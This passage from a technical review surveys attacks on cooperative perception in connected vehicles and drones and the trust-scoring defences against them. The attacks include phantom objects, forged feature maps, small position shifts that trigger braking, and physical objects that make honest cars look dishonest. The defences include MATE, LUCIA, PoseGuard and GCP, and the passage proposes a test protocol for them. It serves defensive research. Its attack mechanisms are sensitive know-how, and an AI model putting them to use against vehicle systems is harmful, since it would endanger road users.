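Setting the factor to 10 separates the two agents best here, but it also lowers the honest agent's trust from 0.95 to 0.66. The score is then no longer the share of reports that are true, and a threshold chosen for one factor would be wrong for another. Honest agents would lose more trust with a worse detector, so the factor has to suit the detector.

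### Forgetting old evidence

A long good record can protect an agent that turns malicious late, for example because someone has hacked it. Before each update, MATE can move the distribution part of the way back to its starting point:

α = (1 − ω) × previous α + ω × starting α

It does the same for β. A larger ω makes old evidence lose weight faster. The table follows an agent that starts at Beta(1,1), agrees with the others in 100 checks and then conflicts with them in every check. Each agreement or conflict counts as 1. The last column shows how a burst of five conflicts would affect an honest agent with the same record.

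| ω | Trust after 100 agreements | Conflicts until trust is below 0.5 | Trust after five conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forgetting) | 0.99 | 101 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 49 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.38 |

At ten checks a second, the agent's trust would stay at 0.5 or above for ten seconds with no forgetting, but for less than a second and a half with ω at 0.05. The difference grows with the length of the record. After 1,000 agreements, it would take 1,001 conflicts to bring its trust below 0.5 without forgetting, and still only 14 with ω at 0.05. Setting ω to 0.2 makes the response faster, but an agent then loses most of its influence after half a second of honest errors.

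Forgetting also helps a dishonest agent recover its trust score. With ω at 0.05, an agent with a long record of nothing but conflicts needs only 14 agreements to get back to 0.5, so it could alternate between lying and behaving well. Giving more weight to negative evidence makes this harder.

If newcomers start at 0.5, a car whose trust has fallen to 0.2 also gains from the identity changes that the ETSI standard requires. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving new agents a high-variance distribution to limit their early influence, but the fusion weight depends on the mean, which is 0.5 for Beta(1,1). Starting at Beta(1,3) would lower the mean to 0.25. A newcomer would then need eight agreements to reach 0.75, and honest cars would have to rebuild their trust after every identity change.

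### MATE at simulated junctions

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA. Four agents, some on cars and some at the roadside, observed junctions with seven or eight other vehicles. Each agent ran a LiDAR detector ten times a second. The researchers recorded ordinary scenes and added the attacks afterwards. They tuned MATE by running several thousand configurations on hundreds of randomly generated attacks, then presented three case studies in detail.

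They measured errors with OSPA, a score that combines position errors with penalties for missing and extra objects. Lower values are better.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent reports stationary phantoms | MATE removed 94% of the error that the attack had added |
| Two of four agents report moving phantoms | Their own OSPA rose from about 1.2 to over 7; MATE reduced the error in the merged picture by 76% on average |
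| One agent hides two real objects | The merged picture hardly changed, because other agents reported the objects; MATE still quickly lowered that agent's trust |

The third case shows an advantage of scoring agents separately from objects. MATE identified a dishonest agent before it had noticeably harmed the merged picture, so the agent's later reports would count for less.

In the first case, the paper gives trust scores of 87 per cent for agents and 92 per cent for tracks, and its introduction describes detecting compromised agents "with near 90% accuracy". These figures measure how close the estimated trust is to the ideal value of 0 or 1, not the share of attackers that MATE caught. For example, a compromised agent with a trust of 0.13 scores 87 per cent. The case studies give no false positive rate to compare with CAD's.

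The second case is also weaker evidence than it seems that MATE works when half the agents are dishonest, because the two agents' phantoms moved at random and would seldom have supported each other. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers can reinforce the same false object. They also did not test an agent that lies about its field of view. An attacker hiding a van could claim that the van was outside its view, and MATE would then record no conflict. MATE has little evidence when few agents share a view, even if they all describe their views honestly.

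### Drones without a central computer

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, adapt the method to drones that watch the ground. There is no central computer, so each drone keeps its own trust estimates for nearby drones and the objects they report, and two drones' estimates for a third can differ. Working out what another drone should see is easier than on the road, because a camera pointing straight down usually has a clear view. The drone's position and the camera's angle of view determine what ground it covers.

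The drones exchange little data. A message with one tracked object takes about 3,400 bits, or 35 kilobits a second at ten messages a second. Sending uncompressed high-definition images at that rate would take nearly 500 megabits a second.

When several drones report the same object, the system weights each report in proportion to the drone's trust. Suppose three drones report a car with equal precision, two with a trust of 0.9 and one with 0.3. The third gets a weight of 0.14. If its reported position is 3 metres off, the combined position is off by 0.43 metres, compared with 1 metre if all three had equal weight. But the weights always add up to 1, so a drone that is the only one to report an object gets the full weight, however low its trust is. The weights therefore give no protection against a phantom that only one drone reports, and the system has to rely on its separate trust in the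 object.

The simulated dataset contains 50 drones over a city. In the main case study, 25 of them shared data, and some began reporting phantom objects after 1.5 seconds. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, fell at first with and without trust scores, but with the scores it returned to its level before the attack. The measures of trust accuracy were near 80 per cent, lower than in MATE's first case study.

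In further tests, Hallyburton and Pajic varied the number of active drones from 10 to 50 and attacked up to half of them. Trust estimates were more accurate with more drones and less accurate when a larger share was attacked, but trust scores still improved precision and recall. Comparing reports could not expose some phantoms because only the attacked drone was observing the area where they appeared. The researchers also warn that a wrong starting opinion about an agent can seriously weaken detection, particularly when there are few drones.

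### Attention as a target and as a defence

MATE and the drone version compare finished lists of objects. In intermediate fusion, many systems already weight the agents' feature maps by what researchers call attention, as AttFuse does. For each place on the grid, the network computes a score s for each agent, and the weight of agent i is

weight = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

If three agents have equal scores, each gets a third of the weight. If one agent scores 4 higher than the other two, it gets 96 per cent. A malicious agent that raises its own score can therefore avoid the dilution that Tu and colleagues observed when a network averages the maps.

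In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) exploited this with SOMBRA, an attack that hides real objects from the victim. One version hides chosen objects and the other hides as many as possible. In tests of four fusion methods on the simulated OPV2V data, both versions succeeded in over 99 per cent of cases. SOMBRA needed to change the feature map only about 1 per cent as much as earlier attacks did. The attacker needed to receive data only from the victim, not from the other honest agents.

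In most of the tests, the attacker had a copy of the victim's network, but the attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the attacker had to use a different one. By contrast, the attack by Tu and colleagues did little damage without a copy. Wang and colleagues report that SOMBRA's success rate was over 90 per cent higher than those of earlier attacks. This seems to conflict with the 99 per cent that Zhang and colleagues achieved when removing vehicles in intermediate fusion, but their attacker could change the feature map without limit and received data from the honest agents.

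LUCIA, a defence from the same paper, gives each agent a trust score based on how consistent its feature map is with the others, then uses the score to adjust the agent's attention. The detector can still use the rest of the shared data and doesn't have to run again for each group of agents.

The adjustment has to be strong because attention can heavily favour one agent. Suppose a defence multiplies exp(s) by the trust score before computing the weights (a simplification of LUCIA's formula). In the example with three agents, lowering the attacker's trust from 1 to 0.1 only reduces its weight from 96 to 73 per cent. Lowering it to 0.01 reduces the weight to 21 per cent.

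LUCIA succeeded against about 95 per cent of the attacks on chosen objects and reduced the rate of mass removal by more than 90 per cent. It restored detection to nearly the level achieved without an attack. Its success rate stayed above 90 per cent against attackers who adapted to it. Wang and colleagues also report that it needed less than a three-hundredth of the extra computation of an earlier defence that repeatedly tests groups of agents.

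These are strong results, but they come from a single simulated dataset, and consistency is a doubtful standard when agents see different things. If only the roadside unit can see the van, its feature map will differ from the others where the van is. Reducing the attention given to its features there could hide the van even without an attack.

### Evidence from outside the messages

All the scores so far depend on comparing the agents' reports, so they become unreliable if most of the reports are false. In the survey *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (*Proceedings of the IEEE*, 2025), Gil, Yemini and colleagues propose also using evidence from the physical world, which can come from cameras, positions, behaviour or the radio signal. They use the term cy-trust for measurable trust between agents that move, sense and communicate. In the earlier version of the survey, they distinguish trust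 based on physical evidence from reputation, which comes from comparing agents' data with each other or with a model of normal behaviour. By that definition, MATE's scores are a form of reputation.

A cy-trust value is a noisy reading between 0 and 1. Individual values can be wrong, but they must average above one half for an honest neighbour and below one half for a malicious one. Gil and colleagues show values measured from radio signals during a Sybil attack on real robots that met this condition.

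Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, prove what robots can achieve with such readings. Each robot holds a number, such as a proposed heading, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours'. This process is called consensus because the numbers move towards a common value. A malicious robot can send any number within a permitted range.

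In classical theory, which uses only the messages, honest agents can always agree only if the number of malicious agents is less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the number of separate paths between any two agents. A ring has two such paths, so even one malicious agent is too many. If 20 robots can all talk to each other directly, the connectivity is 19 and the limit is nine malicious robots.

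With trust readings, each honest robot i keeps a running total for each neighbour j:

total = Σ (reading − 1/2)

It includes a neighbour's number only while that neighbour's total is zero or higher. Let c be the distance between the average reading and one half. After n readings, the probability that a neighbour is on the wrong side of zero is at most

exp(−2 × n × c²)

If honest neighbours average 0.7 and malicious ones 0.3, c is 0.2, and the probability is at most 1.8 per cent after 50 readings and 0.03 per cent after 100. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the same guarantee takes four times as many readings.

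Each honest robot therefore makes only a finite number of mistakes about its neighbours. After its last mistake, it ignores every malicious neighbour and includes every honest one. The honest robots then converge, however many malicious robots there are. The false numbers they accepted earlier can still shift the value they agree on, but they can limit this shift by collecting readings for a while before they start averaging.

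The guaranteed limit on the shift is too loose to be useful at first. In one example, there are five honest and 15 malicious robots, readings of the honest robots average 0.7 and those of the malicious ones 0.3, and no neighbour has more than a tenth of the weight. After 100 readings of each neighbour, the limit that holds with 95 per cent probability is larger than any error that could occur. After 200 readings, it is 0.6 per cent of the largest permitted value, which is less than half a degree if headings may be up to 60 degrees from north. At ten readings a second, the robots would have to wait 20 seconds to collect 200 readings.

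The proof assumes that the honest robots form a connected network without passing through malicious ones, and that the readings are independent. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart from the same radio reflections may not be independent, and the robots would then need to wait longer. The honest robots do not need a majority because the proof also assumes that the readings favour honest neighbours on average, whatever the malicious ones send. If honest and malicious robots both averaged 0.5, the readings would contain no information. If an attacker raised its average to 0.55, its total would keep growing, and more readings would make the robots more certain to accept it.

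This matters for cooperative perception because different kinds of evidence meet the assumption for different attacks. Radio direction can expose one transmitter that poses as 15 cars, but a hacked car with its own radio at its true position would pass the same test, whatever it reports about the van. Exposing that car would require checking the content of its report, for example against a camera with a view of the same road.

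The running total is also slow to reflect a change in behaviour, which is the problem that forgetting is meant to solve. If a neighbour averages 0.7 for 1,000 readings and then 0.3, it takes about another 1,000 readings for its total to fall below zero. Yemini and colleagues assume that each neighbour's readings follow the same distribution throughout, so their proof does not cover a robot that turns malicious later. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) examines attacks that change over time.

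A builder could combine the two kinds of trust by using radio evidence to set each identity's starting trust in a system like MATE, then letting agreements and conflicts change it. Fifteen false identities would begin with very little influence, while a hacked car would begin with normal trust and lose it as others contradicted its reports. None of the studies described here tested this combination.

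## Testing the checks against an attacker who knows them

Researchers have mostly tested the defences in the last three sections against attacks that already existed. These tests show that a defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it, but a real attacker can read the paper, run the published code and look for changes that the check does not flag.

Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of one attack and 10 per cent of another. Over an even mix of the two, it catches about 52 per cent, but an attacker who has tried both will use only the second. The number that matters is therefore

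protection = lowest detection rate over all attacks open to the attacker

Nobody can try every attack, so a published detection rate is an upper limit that falls whenever someone finds a better attack. The limit is of little use if the test includes only attacks older than the defence. For example, LUCIA stopped more than 90 per cent of attacks that its own developers had adapted to it, but it was almost useless in a later test with two attackers, described below.

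### Small shifts of real vehicles

CAD, the check based on occupancy maps, flags an invented van but can miss a small error in a real van's reported position. Zhang, Zhang and Mao exploited this with their PosePert attack. One participating car alters its feature map so that the ego car detects a real vehicle up to half a metre from its true position, and repeats this in successive frames.

Half a metre matters because driving software infers motion from successive positions. Suppose a car in the next lane is driving straight ahead, and the attacker shifts its apparent position sideways by 17, 33 and then 50 centimetres in three frames, a tenth of a second apart. The car now seems to be drifting towards the ego car's lane at about 1.7 metres per second, which would move it 3.3 metres, almost a full lane, in two seconds. In the tests, shifts of this size led to an error of about 1.4 metres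 in the tracked position and typically 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path.

A "move-in" attack makes a harmless vehicle seem to enter the ego car's lane, so the ego car brakes unnecessarily. A "move-out" attack makes a real obstacle seem to be out of the way. The attacker needs a copy of the perception network, but not the ego car's tracking or planning software or the other agents' data for the current frame.

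Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested single frames, 300 simulated ones from OPV2V and 200 recorded ones from V2X-Real, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted an attack as successful when the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with a box at the position the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in 75 to 94 per cent of the simulated frames, depending on the fusion method, and in 76 per cent of the recorded ones. Giving the ego car a different encoder did not protect it. With HEAL, which translates between the feature maps of different encoders, the attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent when both cars used the same encoder.

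They then attacked three frames in each of 102 simulated and 45 recorded driving sequences, with shifts of at most half a metre. The software predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres of the ego car in 19 to 50 per cent of the simulated sequences, but in only 7 to 11 per cent of the recorded ones. They treated that distance as close enough to trigger emergency braking.

The table gives the percentage of attacks each defence detected, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5 per cent. PoseGuard is the repair Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose.

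| | Single frames, shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, simulated | Sequences, shifts up to 0.5 m, simulated | Sequences, shifts up to 0.5 m, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73 | 5–13 | 6–7 |
| LUCIA | 7–10 | 5–9 | 4 |
| MADE | 8–9 | 7–8 | 6 |
| PoseGuard | 96–99 | 58–84 | 49–53 |

LUCIA and MADE did hardly better than a check that flagged one case in 20 at random, which would detect 5 per cent of attacks. ROBOSAC and MATE, tested on single frames, detected at most 5 per cent.

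LUCIA fails because it compares whole feature maps. A map has about 140,000 locations and the attack changes around 50 of them, so the attacker's average trust score only fell from 0.509 to 0.494. CAD checks individual locations, and in the earlier calculation it could flag a sideways shift of 0.43 metres. But that requires free ground beside the vehicle and a box that moves the full distance, and the two probably seldom occur together in traffic.

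### From a wrong box to a braking car

The ego car's movements in a recording are fixed, so a recording can't show what the car would have done next. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore also ran a **closed-loop** test in CARLA, in which the ego car perceives, plans and moves, and each movement changes what it senses next.

In 9 of 12 move-in runs, the car braked on a clear road, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In 4 of 10 move-out runs, it braked late for a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The time left before a collision dropped from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1.

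These runs are the best evidence so far that a small error in a shared picture can change how a car drives. But there were only 12 runs, and with 9 successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Speeds were low, around 22 km/h. The ego car's only collaborator was the attacker, so no honest agent could contradict the false position.

### PoseGuard and its weak point

PoseGuard examines one object at a time, in three steps:

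1. It selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego car's planned path.
2. For each of these, it compares the box from the shared picture with the box from the ego car's own sensors, and drops the object if the two agree.
3. For the rest, it compares the agents' feature maps only in the area around the object. A large difference triggers an alarm.

Comparing only the area around the object makes the attack stand out by a factor of three to nine. The whole check takes less than 5 milliseconds.

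PoseGuard mainly detects forged features by their unusual strength, which helps them override the honest agents' data. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested a gentler attack using forged features of normal strength, PoseGuard's detection rate on simulated single frames dropped to 9 to 15 per cent. The gentler attack was less effective, but it still moved the box as intended in 42 to 68 per cent of frames. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard would accept that loss to avoid detection. The driving sequences and closed-loop runs used only the stronger attack, so they don't show how often the gentler one would make a car brake.

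False alarms may also be a problem. At a rate of 5 per cent, checking a single object ten times a second would cause a false alarm every two seconds. The second step should remove many of them, but the comparison of defences tested only the third step.

PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 cases in the closed-loop runs, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 87 per cent. The system doesn't correct the false position, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao leave recovery to later work.

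### Making an honest car look dishonest

PosePert evades the defence, while TrustFlip, by Liu and colleagues, exploits it. Consistency checks assume that an agent that contradicts the others is probably malicious. TrustFlip puts an object on the road that looks different from different sides, so honest agents really do disagree and the checks can treat one of them as malicious.

Suppose an attacker tows such an object in front of the second car at the junction. The ego car and the roadside unit detect a vehicle there, but the second car, directly behind the object, detects nothing and so reports nothing. The defence wrongly flags the second car as hiding a vehicle and ignores its reports. If only the second car could see the van behind the truck, the ego car can no longer detect the van.

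Liu and colleagues designed three objects: a reshaped car body, an attachment for an ordinary car and a free-standing structure. An attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and the defence to design them, but only needs to know roughly where the cars are to use them on the road.

The table shows results, in per cent, for the strongest object against each defence on the simulated OPV2V data. For MATE, MADE and LUCIA, the figure is the share of cases in which the defence penalised the honest car. For CAD, it is the share of frames in which CAD reported a conflict at the object, which is a weaker criterion because a conflict alone doesn't determine which car is to blame. TrustReflect is the proposed repair.

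| Defence | No attack | TrustFlip | TrustFlip, with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9 | 87.8 | 28.6 |
| MADE | 9.9 | 52.1 | 9.2 |
| LUCIA | 36.6 | 57.5 | 10.3 |
| CAD | – | 50.8 | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues' highest reported rate, 87.76 per cent, is for MATE with one particular detector. With another detector, PIXOR, the rate was 42.9 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent without an attack. The first column is worrying in itself because, by the criterion used here, LUCIA penalised an honest car in more than a third of the frames without an attack.

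The largest loss of AP, 6.0 points, occurred with LUCIA and the reshaped car. LUCIA penalised the honest car in 32.9 per cent of frames, barely up from 31.7, so wrongful exclusion probably explains little of the loss. Much of it may come from cars failing to detect the object itself. To measure the largest loss that wrongful exclusion could cause, Liu and colleagues also left the honest car out of every frame, and AP fell by an average of 4.8 to 10.6 points. An attacker who chooses the place and the victim can cause larger losses, up to 13 points in selected scenarios.

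### Which steps were simulated and which were physical

Liu and colleagues tested wrongful blame only on computers. The OPV2V scenes are entirely simulated. For V2X-Real, they inserted the object's calculated LiDAR points into recordings of real traffic. MATE penalised the honest car in 55.2 per cent of these cases, but also in 27.8 per cent without an attack, because noisy tracking in real data produces many conflicts.

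The physical tests checked only the first step of the attack, which is getting a LiDAR to receive different data from different sides. Liu and colleagues built full-size prototypes of the attachment and the free-standing structure and scanned them on a closed road, with everything stationary. A detector missed both from behind and found both from the side. The prototypes had the basic shapes, not the computer-optimised ones that the simulated attack relied on.

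The researchers also printed the optimised shapes at 1:35 scale and scanned them from behind. The free-standing structure returned almost no points, but the reshaped car and the attachment produced clear outlines. The reshaped car had achieved 87.76 per cent, but nobody has shown that a full-size version would escape detection from behind. No physical test involved several cars exchanging reports or running a defence.

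### Sensitivity and wrong blame

A defence has to react when agents disagree about a single object, because one false van can cause an accident. But the same disagreement arises when one honest agent has a worse view than the others. The more readily a defence reacts to small conflicts, the more easily an attacker can turn it against an honest agent. Liu and colleagues call this a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution.

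Repeated misses usually help to distinguish lying from error, but TrustFlip makes them unreliable evidence. In one of the simulated tests, a car behind an ordinary vehicle missed it in 9 per cent of frames. If such misses were independent, an honest car would miss the vehicle ten times in a row about once in 24 billion attempts, so a trust score could safely treat ten misses in a row as proof of lying. With the reshaped car in front, the miss rate was 91 per cent. Under the same assumption, an honest car would miss it ten times in a row 38 per cent of the time, but the trust score would still treat those misses as proof of lying.

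TrustFlip seldom worked against ROBOSAC, because one disputed object hardly changes the overall match between two sets of boxes. ROBOSAC missed nearly all of PosePert's shifts for the same reason. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues made LUCIA average over larger areas, it blamed the honest car less often but lost the local differences it needs to detect a forged object. A low success rate for TrustFlip can therefore mean that a defence assigns blame correctly or that it detects very little, and a builder has to test the defence with real fabrications to find out which.

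TrustReflect is designed to separate the two questions. Each car first runs the defence on its own data. If the result looks suspicious in some area, the car marks that area as uncertain in its message, and the other cars leave it out of both the trust calculation and the shared picture. This needs one extra field in the message and no retraining. TrustReflect cut TrustFlip's success rate by 35 to 100 per cent, depending on the defence and the object. With MATE, the honest car still lost its trusted status in 28.6 per cent of cases.

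A dishonest agent can't use TrustReflect to insert a phantom, since the others ignore whatever it marks as uncertain, but it can use TrustReflect to withhold information. If a hacked roadside unit is the only agent that can see behind the truck, it can mark that stretch of road as uncertain and hide the van without losing trust. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it. They also did not test an attacker who designs the object with TrustReflect in mind.

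### Errors where the ego car sees least

Most of the defences that exclude agents rely on the ego car's own detections, which are least reliable where the ego car has a poor view. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called blind area confusion that exploits this weakness. The malicious agent uses the data the ego car shares to estimate where the ego car sees badly, and concentrates false detections there. An honest collaborator also adds mostly objects the ego car has missed, so the malicious agent looks like an honest one.

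The attack was tested on simulated V2X-Sim data. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. PGD is the standard attack in earlier papers, and "voting" keeps a box only if enough agents report it. When all agents were honest, AP was 80.5.

| | PGD, two attackers, 25% of messages false | Blind-area attack, two attackers, 25% false | Blind-area attack, three attackers, 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|
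| No defence | 36.7 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 64.0 | 51.9 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Voting | 71.2 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| Ego car alone | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

The blind-area attack does less damage than PGD when there is no defence, but more when there is one. MADE was the best of the older defences against PGD and the worst against the blind-area attack, so a builder relying on a ranking based on old attacks would have chosen the wrong defence. In the last column, all three published defences from before GCP do worse than a car that ignores its collaborators. Simple voting does slightly better than all three.

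GCP repairs the comparison in two ways. First, it weights each disagreement by how confident the ego car is at that place, so a collaborator that reports a van behind the truck isn't penalised for it. Second, it checks low-confidence objects over time. A real van at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, and its boxes form a smooth path. GCP traces each low-confidence box back through earlier frames and passes the path to a network trained on normal motion. A path that the network can't reproduce well counts against the sender, and so does a box with no earlier match.

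Under the blind-area attack, AP was 69.2 with the confidence weighting alone, 66.0 with the check over time alone, and 76.6 with both. A new collaborator has no past frames to check, so GCP relies on the weighting alone until enough frames have accumulated (five in most of the tests). When the two attackers planned their changes jointly, AP with GCP fell by a further 2.4 points.

In their abstract, Tao and colleagues claim an advantage of 5 to 8 per cent under other attacks. The detailed results show a lead there of less than one point over the best older defence, so the real improvement is against the blind-area attack. When nobody attacked, GCP lowered AP from 80.5 to 78.4, losing about an eighth of the benefit of sharing. Tao and colleagues used a small sample from one scene to choose a setting that found every attack, but that setting allows an average of up to 36 per cent of accusations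 to be against honest agents.

Many of the false objects in these tests appeared and disappeared because the attackers alternated between false and honest messages. Tao and colleagues note that an attacker who moves objects slowly and plausibly might evade GCP, and say that such attacks remain unexplored because they are hard to compute in real time. PosePert, published later, moves objects in small steps and takes 36 milliseconds per frame. It also moves vehicles that the ego car sees well, and GCP's check over time mostly excludes those vehicles. Neither paper tests GCP against PosePert.

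### Several attackers who resemble each other

LUCIA assigns more trust to agents whose feature maps are closer to the others'. Suppose five agents share data, and the typical distance between two honest maps is 1.0 because the agents have different views. A malicious map is 1.2 away from an honest one. If one of the five is an attacker, its map's average distance to the other four is 1.2, while each honest map's average is 1.05, so the attacker gets the lowest trust.

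Now suppose two attackers have maps that are only 0.5 apart. Each attacker's average distance is (0.5 + 3 × 1.2) / 4 = 1.03, while an honest agent's is (2 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.2) / 4 = 1.1. The attackers are in the minority, but they now get more trust than the honest agents.

He et al. found this kind of collapse when they tested Pretend Benign, a 2025 attack, on OPV2V. They used Where2comm, a fusion method that saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the feature map that seem most useful to the receiver. This helps an attacker, because the receiver requests data about the areas where it can't check what it receives. Like the blind-area attack, Pretend Benign concentrates errors where the ego car is unsure and keeps the rest of the map looking normal. A single attacker lowered AP from 91 to 37 while adding fewer than two false boxes per frame, compared with 29 for PGD.

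The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under Pretend Benign. GLST is the defence that He and colleagues propose.

| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but had almost no effect against two. With two attackers, it gave honest agents an average trust of 0.68 and the attackers 0.62, too small a gap to separate them. Its AP also collapsed under PGD, from 85 with one attacker to 5 with two.

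GLST combines three measures of trust. The first resembles LUCIA's and compares whole feature maps. The second has the most weight and measures how far each agent departs from a reference, but only in places where the ego car is uncertain and its feature map shows strong activity. The reference is the ego car's own map when there are three agents or fewer, and an average weighted by trust when there are more. The third compares the spatial pattern of each agent's features with the ego car's. With two attackers, GLST gave honest agents an average trust of 0.32 and attackers 0.02.

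He et al. describe the defence as robust against coordinated attackers, but in their experiments each attacker computed its changes independently. The attackers probably resembled each other because they all used the same method on the same ego car. Attackers that coordinated their changes, or tuned them to GLST's three measures, might do more harm.

The results also lack a comparison with the ego car driving alone. In the original OPV2V tests, a lone car with the same type of detector reached an AP of 67.9. The set-ups differ, but GLST's AP of 67 against three or four attackers may be no better than ignoring all the other agents. ROBOSAC did far better against two attackers than against one, which He and colleagues do not explain, so its scores are hard to interpret. They also give no results for GLST without an attack. Two of GLST's three measures can use the ego car's map as the standard,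 so it might penalise an honest agent for seeing what the ego car can't.

### A test protocol

These cases suggest seven things that a builder should test before relying on a defence.

1. **Attacker knowledge.** Give the attacker the defence's code and thresholds and let the attacker adjust to them. Report the worst result as well as the average, and repeat the test after every repair.
2. **Number of liars.** Start with none and continue until liars outnumber honest agents. Test liars who act separately and liars who support the same false object.
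3. **Attacks on the ego agent.** Spoof the ego car's own LiDAR or position while its collaborators are honest, and record how many of them it excludes.
4. **Honest error.** Add realistic errors in position, heading and timing, and include objects that only one honest agent can see. Record how often the defence blames that agent.
5. **Closed-loop outcomes.** Let the car react. Count collisions and unnecessary braking with the defence switched on and off.
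6. **False alarms.** Run the defence on ordinary traffic with thresholds fixed in advance, and report alarms per hour of driving. It takes about 300 independent trials without a single false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent.
7. **Single-agent baseline.** Compare every result with the ego car driving on its own sensors. A defence that scores below this baseline makes cooperation harmful.

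The table shows which studies meet each item. A study is listed under the name of its attack or defence.

| Item | Met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | LUCIA, against attackers who adapted to it; TrustFlip, against four older defences | PosePert and GCP, whose attacks target older defences but not their own repairs |
| Number of liars | GCP, with none to three, separate and colluding; MADE, with up to three of three collaborators | ROBOSAC and PRBI, with up to four of five agents; GLST, with one to four separate attackers; CAD, with two |
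| Attacks on the ego agent | None | PRBI and MATE, which do not need a trusted ego car |
| Honest error | CAD, for position, heading and timing | MADE, PosePert and TrustFlip, through noise in recorded data |
| Closed-loop outcomes | PosePert, for the attack only | CAD, with driving software run on recordings |
| False alarms | None, per hour of driving | MADE, GCP and TrustFlip, without an attack; CAD, in frames under attack |
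| Single-agent baseline | ROBOSAC, MADE and GCP | CAD, for the ego car's map alone |

The two largest gaps are in the third and fifth rows. None of the studies tests whether an ego car with spoofed sensors would exclude its honest collaborators. PoseGuard raised an alarm in every closed-loop run, but the car did not act on it, so there is no evidence yet that an alarm from any of these defences would have prevented the braking or the collision.

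## Deciding how the robot acts when reports conflict

An alarm is useful only if the car responds to it well. If the roadside unit at the junction reports a van behind the truck and the second car reports an empty road, the ego car still has to decide whether to turn.

A robot doesn't always have to identify the false report before it acts. Gil and colleagues distinguish security, the ability to detect or prevent an attack, from resilience, the ability to overcome one, and point out that resilience sometimes requires no detection. For example, a car that waits until its own sensors cover the road is safe whichever report is false.

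### Six responses at the junction

| Response | When it is safe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust own sensors only | If the car treats road it cannot see as possibly occupied | Loses the help it needs behind the truck |
| Ignore the disputed area | If nothing from that area can reach the car's path | Removes a real van as readily as a false one |
| Keep the more cautious report | While the car waits at the line | One dishonest agent can hold the car there |
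| Slow down | On the approach to the junction | A few seconds each time |
| Stop | Before the line, but not halfway across the main road | Delay, and a risk of being hit from behind |
| Move for a better view | If the front of the car stays out of the van's path | Takes time and may reveal little |

When TrustReflect masks a disputed area, the planner has to treat that area as unknown. If the planner treats it as free road, the ego car may turn in front of a real van.

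A robot that slows down early can still choose its other options later. Once the brakes act, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but little more than 1 metre from 15 km/h.

How much the car gains by edging forward depends on where its sensors are. Suppose the truck is 2.5 metres wide, its nearest corner is 8 metres along the road, and the van's path runs 4 metres out from the kerb. A sensor 2 metres behind the kerb line covers the van's path only to about 11 metres. If the car moves forward until its bumper is level with the truck's outer side, a sensor in the bumper has a clear view along the road, but a sensor on the roof, 2 metres further back, covers only 14 metres. The van travels that far in one second, so if the turn takes four seconds, the car needs about 56 metres of clear road.

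Keeping the more cautious report protects the ego car from a hidden van, but an attacker can exploit this rule by reporting a phantom van whenever the road is clear. The car can limit the damage by giving each report an expiry time. If the hidden stretch is 30 metres long, a van travelling at 50 km/h must come into view within about 2.2 seconds. If none appears, the car can discard the report and lower the sender's trust score. The attacker can then report another van, but each false report lowers its trust score further.

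The rule should be stricter for reports that a road is empty. One such report shouldn't be enough to send the ego car across, because a single dishonest agent could then cause a crash. Matching reports from two agents that see the road from different positions and run different software would be better evidence.

Hu and colleagues found that research on cooperative driving up to May 2026 still relied mainly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests, so there is little evidence from real roads about which response to conflicting reports works best.

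### Vehicles that act on false messages

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when cars act on false messages. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received.

False reports of speed and motion did the most harm, raising collisions from 66 without an attack to 105. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h. The car behind it accelerated almost from a standstill and hit it two seconds later at about 24 km/h. A car that rejected any command to speed up that conflicted with its own sensor readings would probably have avoided this collision. The researchers had switched off the simulator's normal safe-speed check while a car was following such commands, so the results apply to cars that rely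 too heavily on messages.

The other attacks changed the number of collisions by between −6 and +10. Gaber and colleagues ran each case once, in one traffic scenario, so changes of that size may be due to chance. The test provides little evidence about needless stops, because false emergency-braking warnings led to only five braking commands in the case designed to test them.

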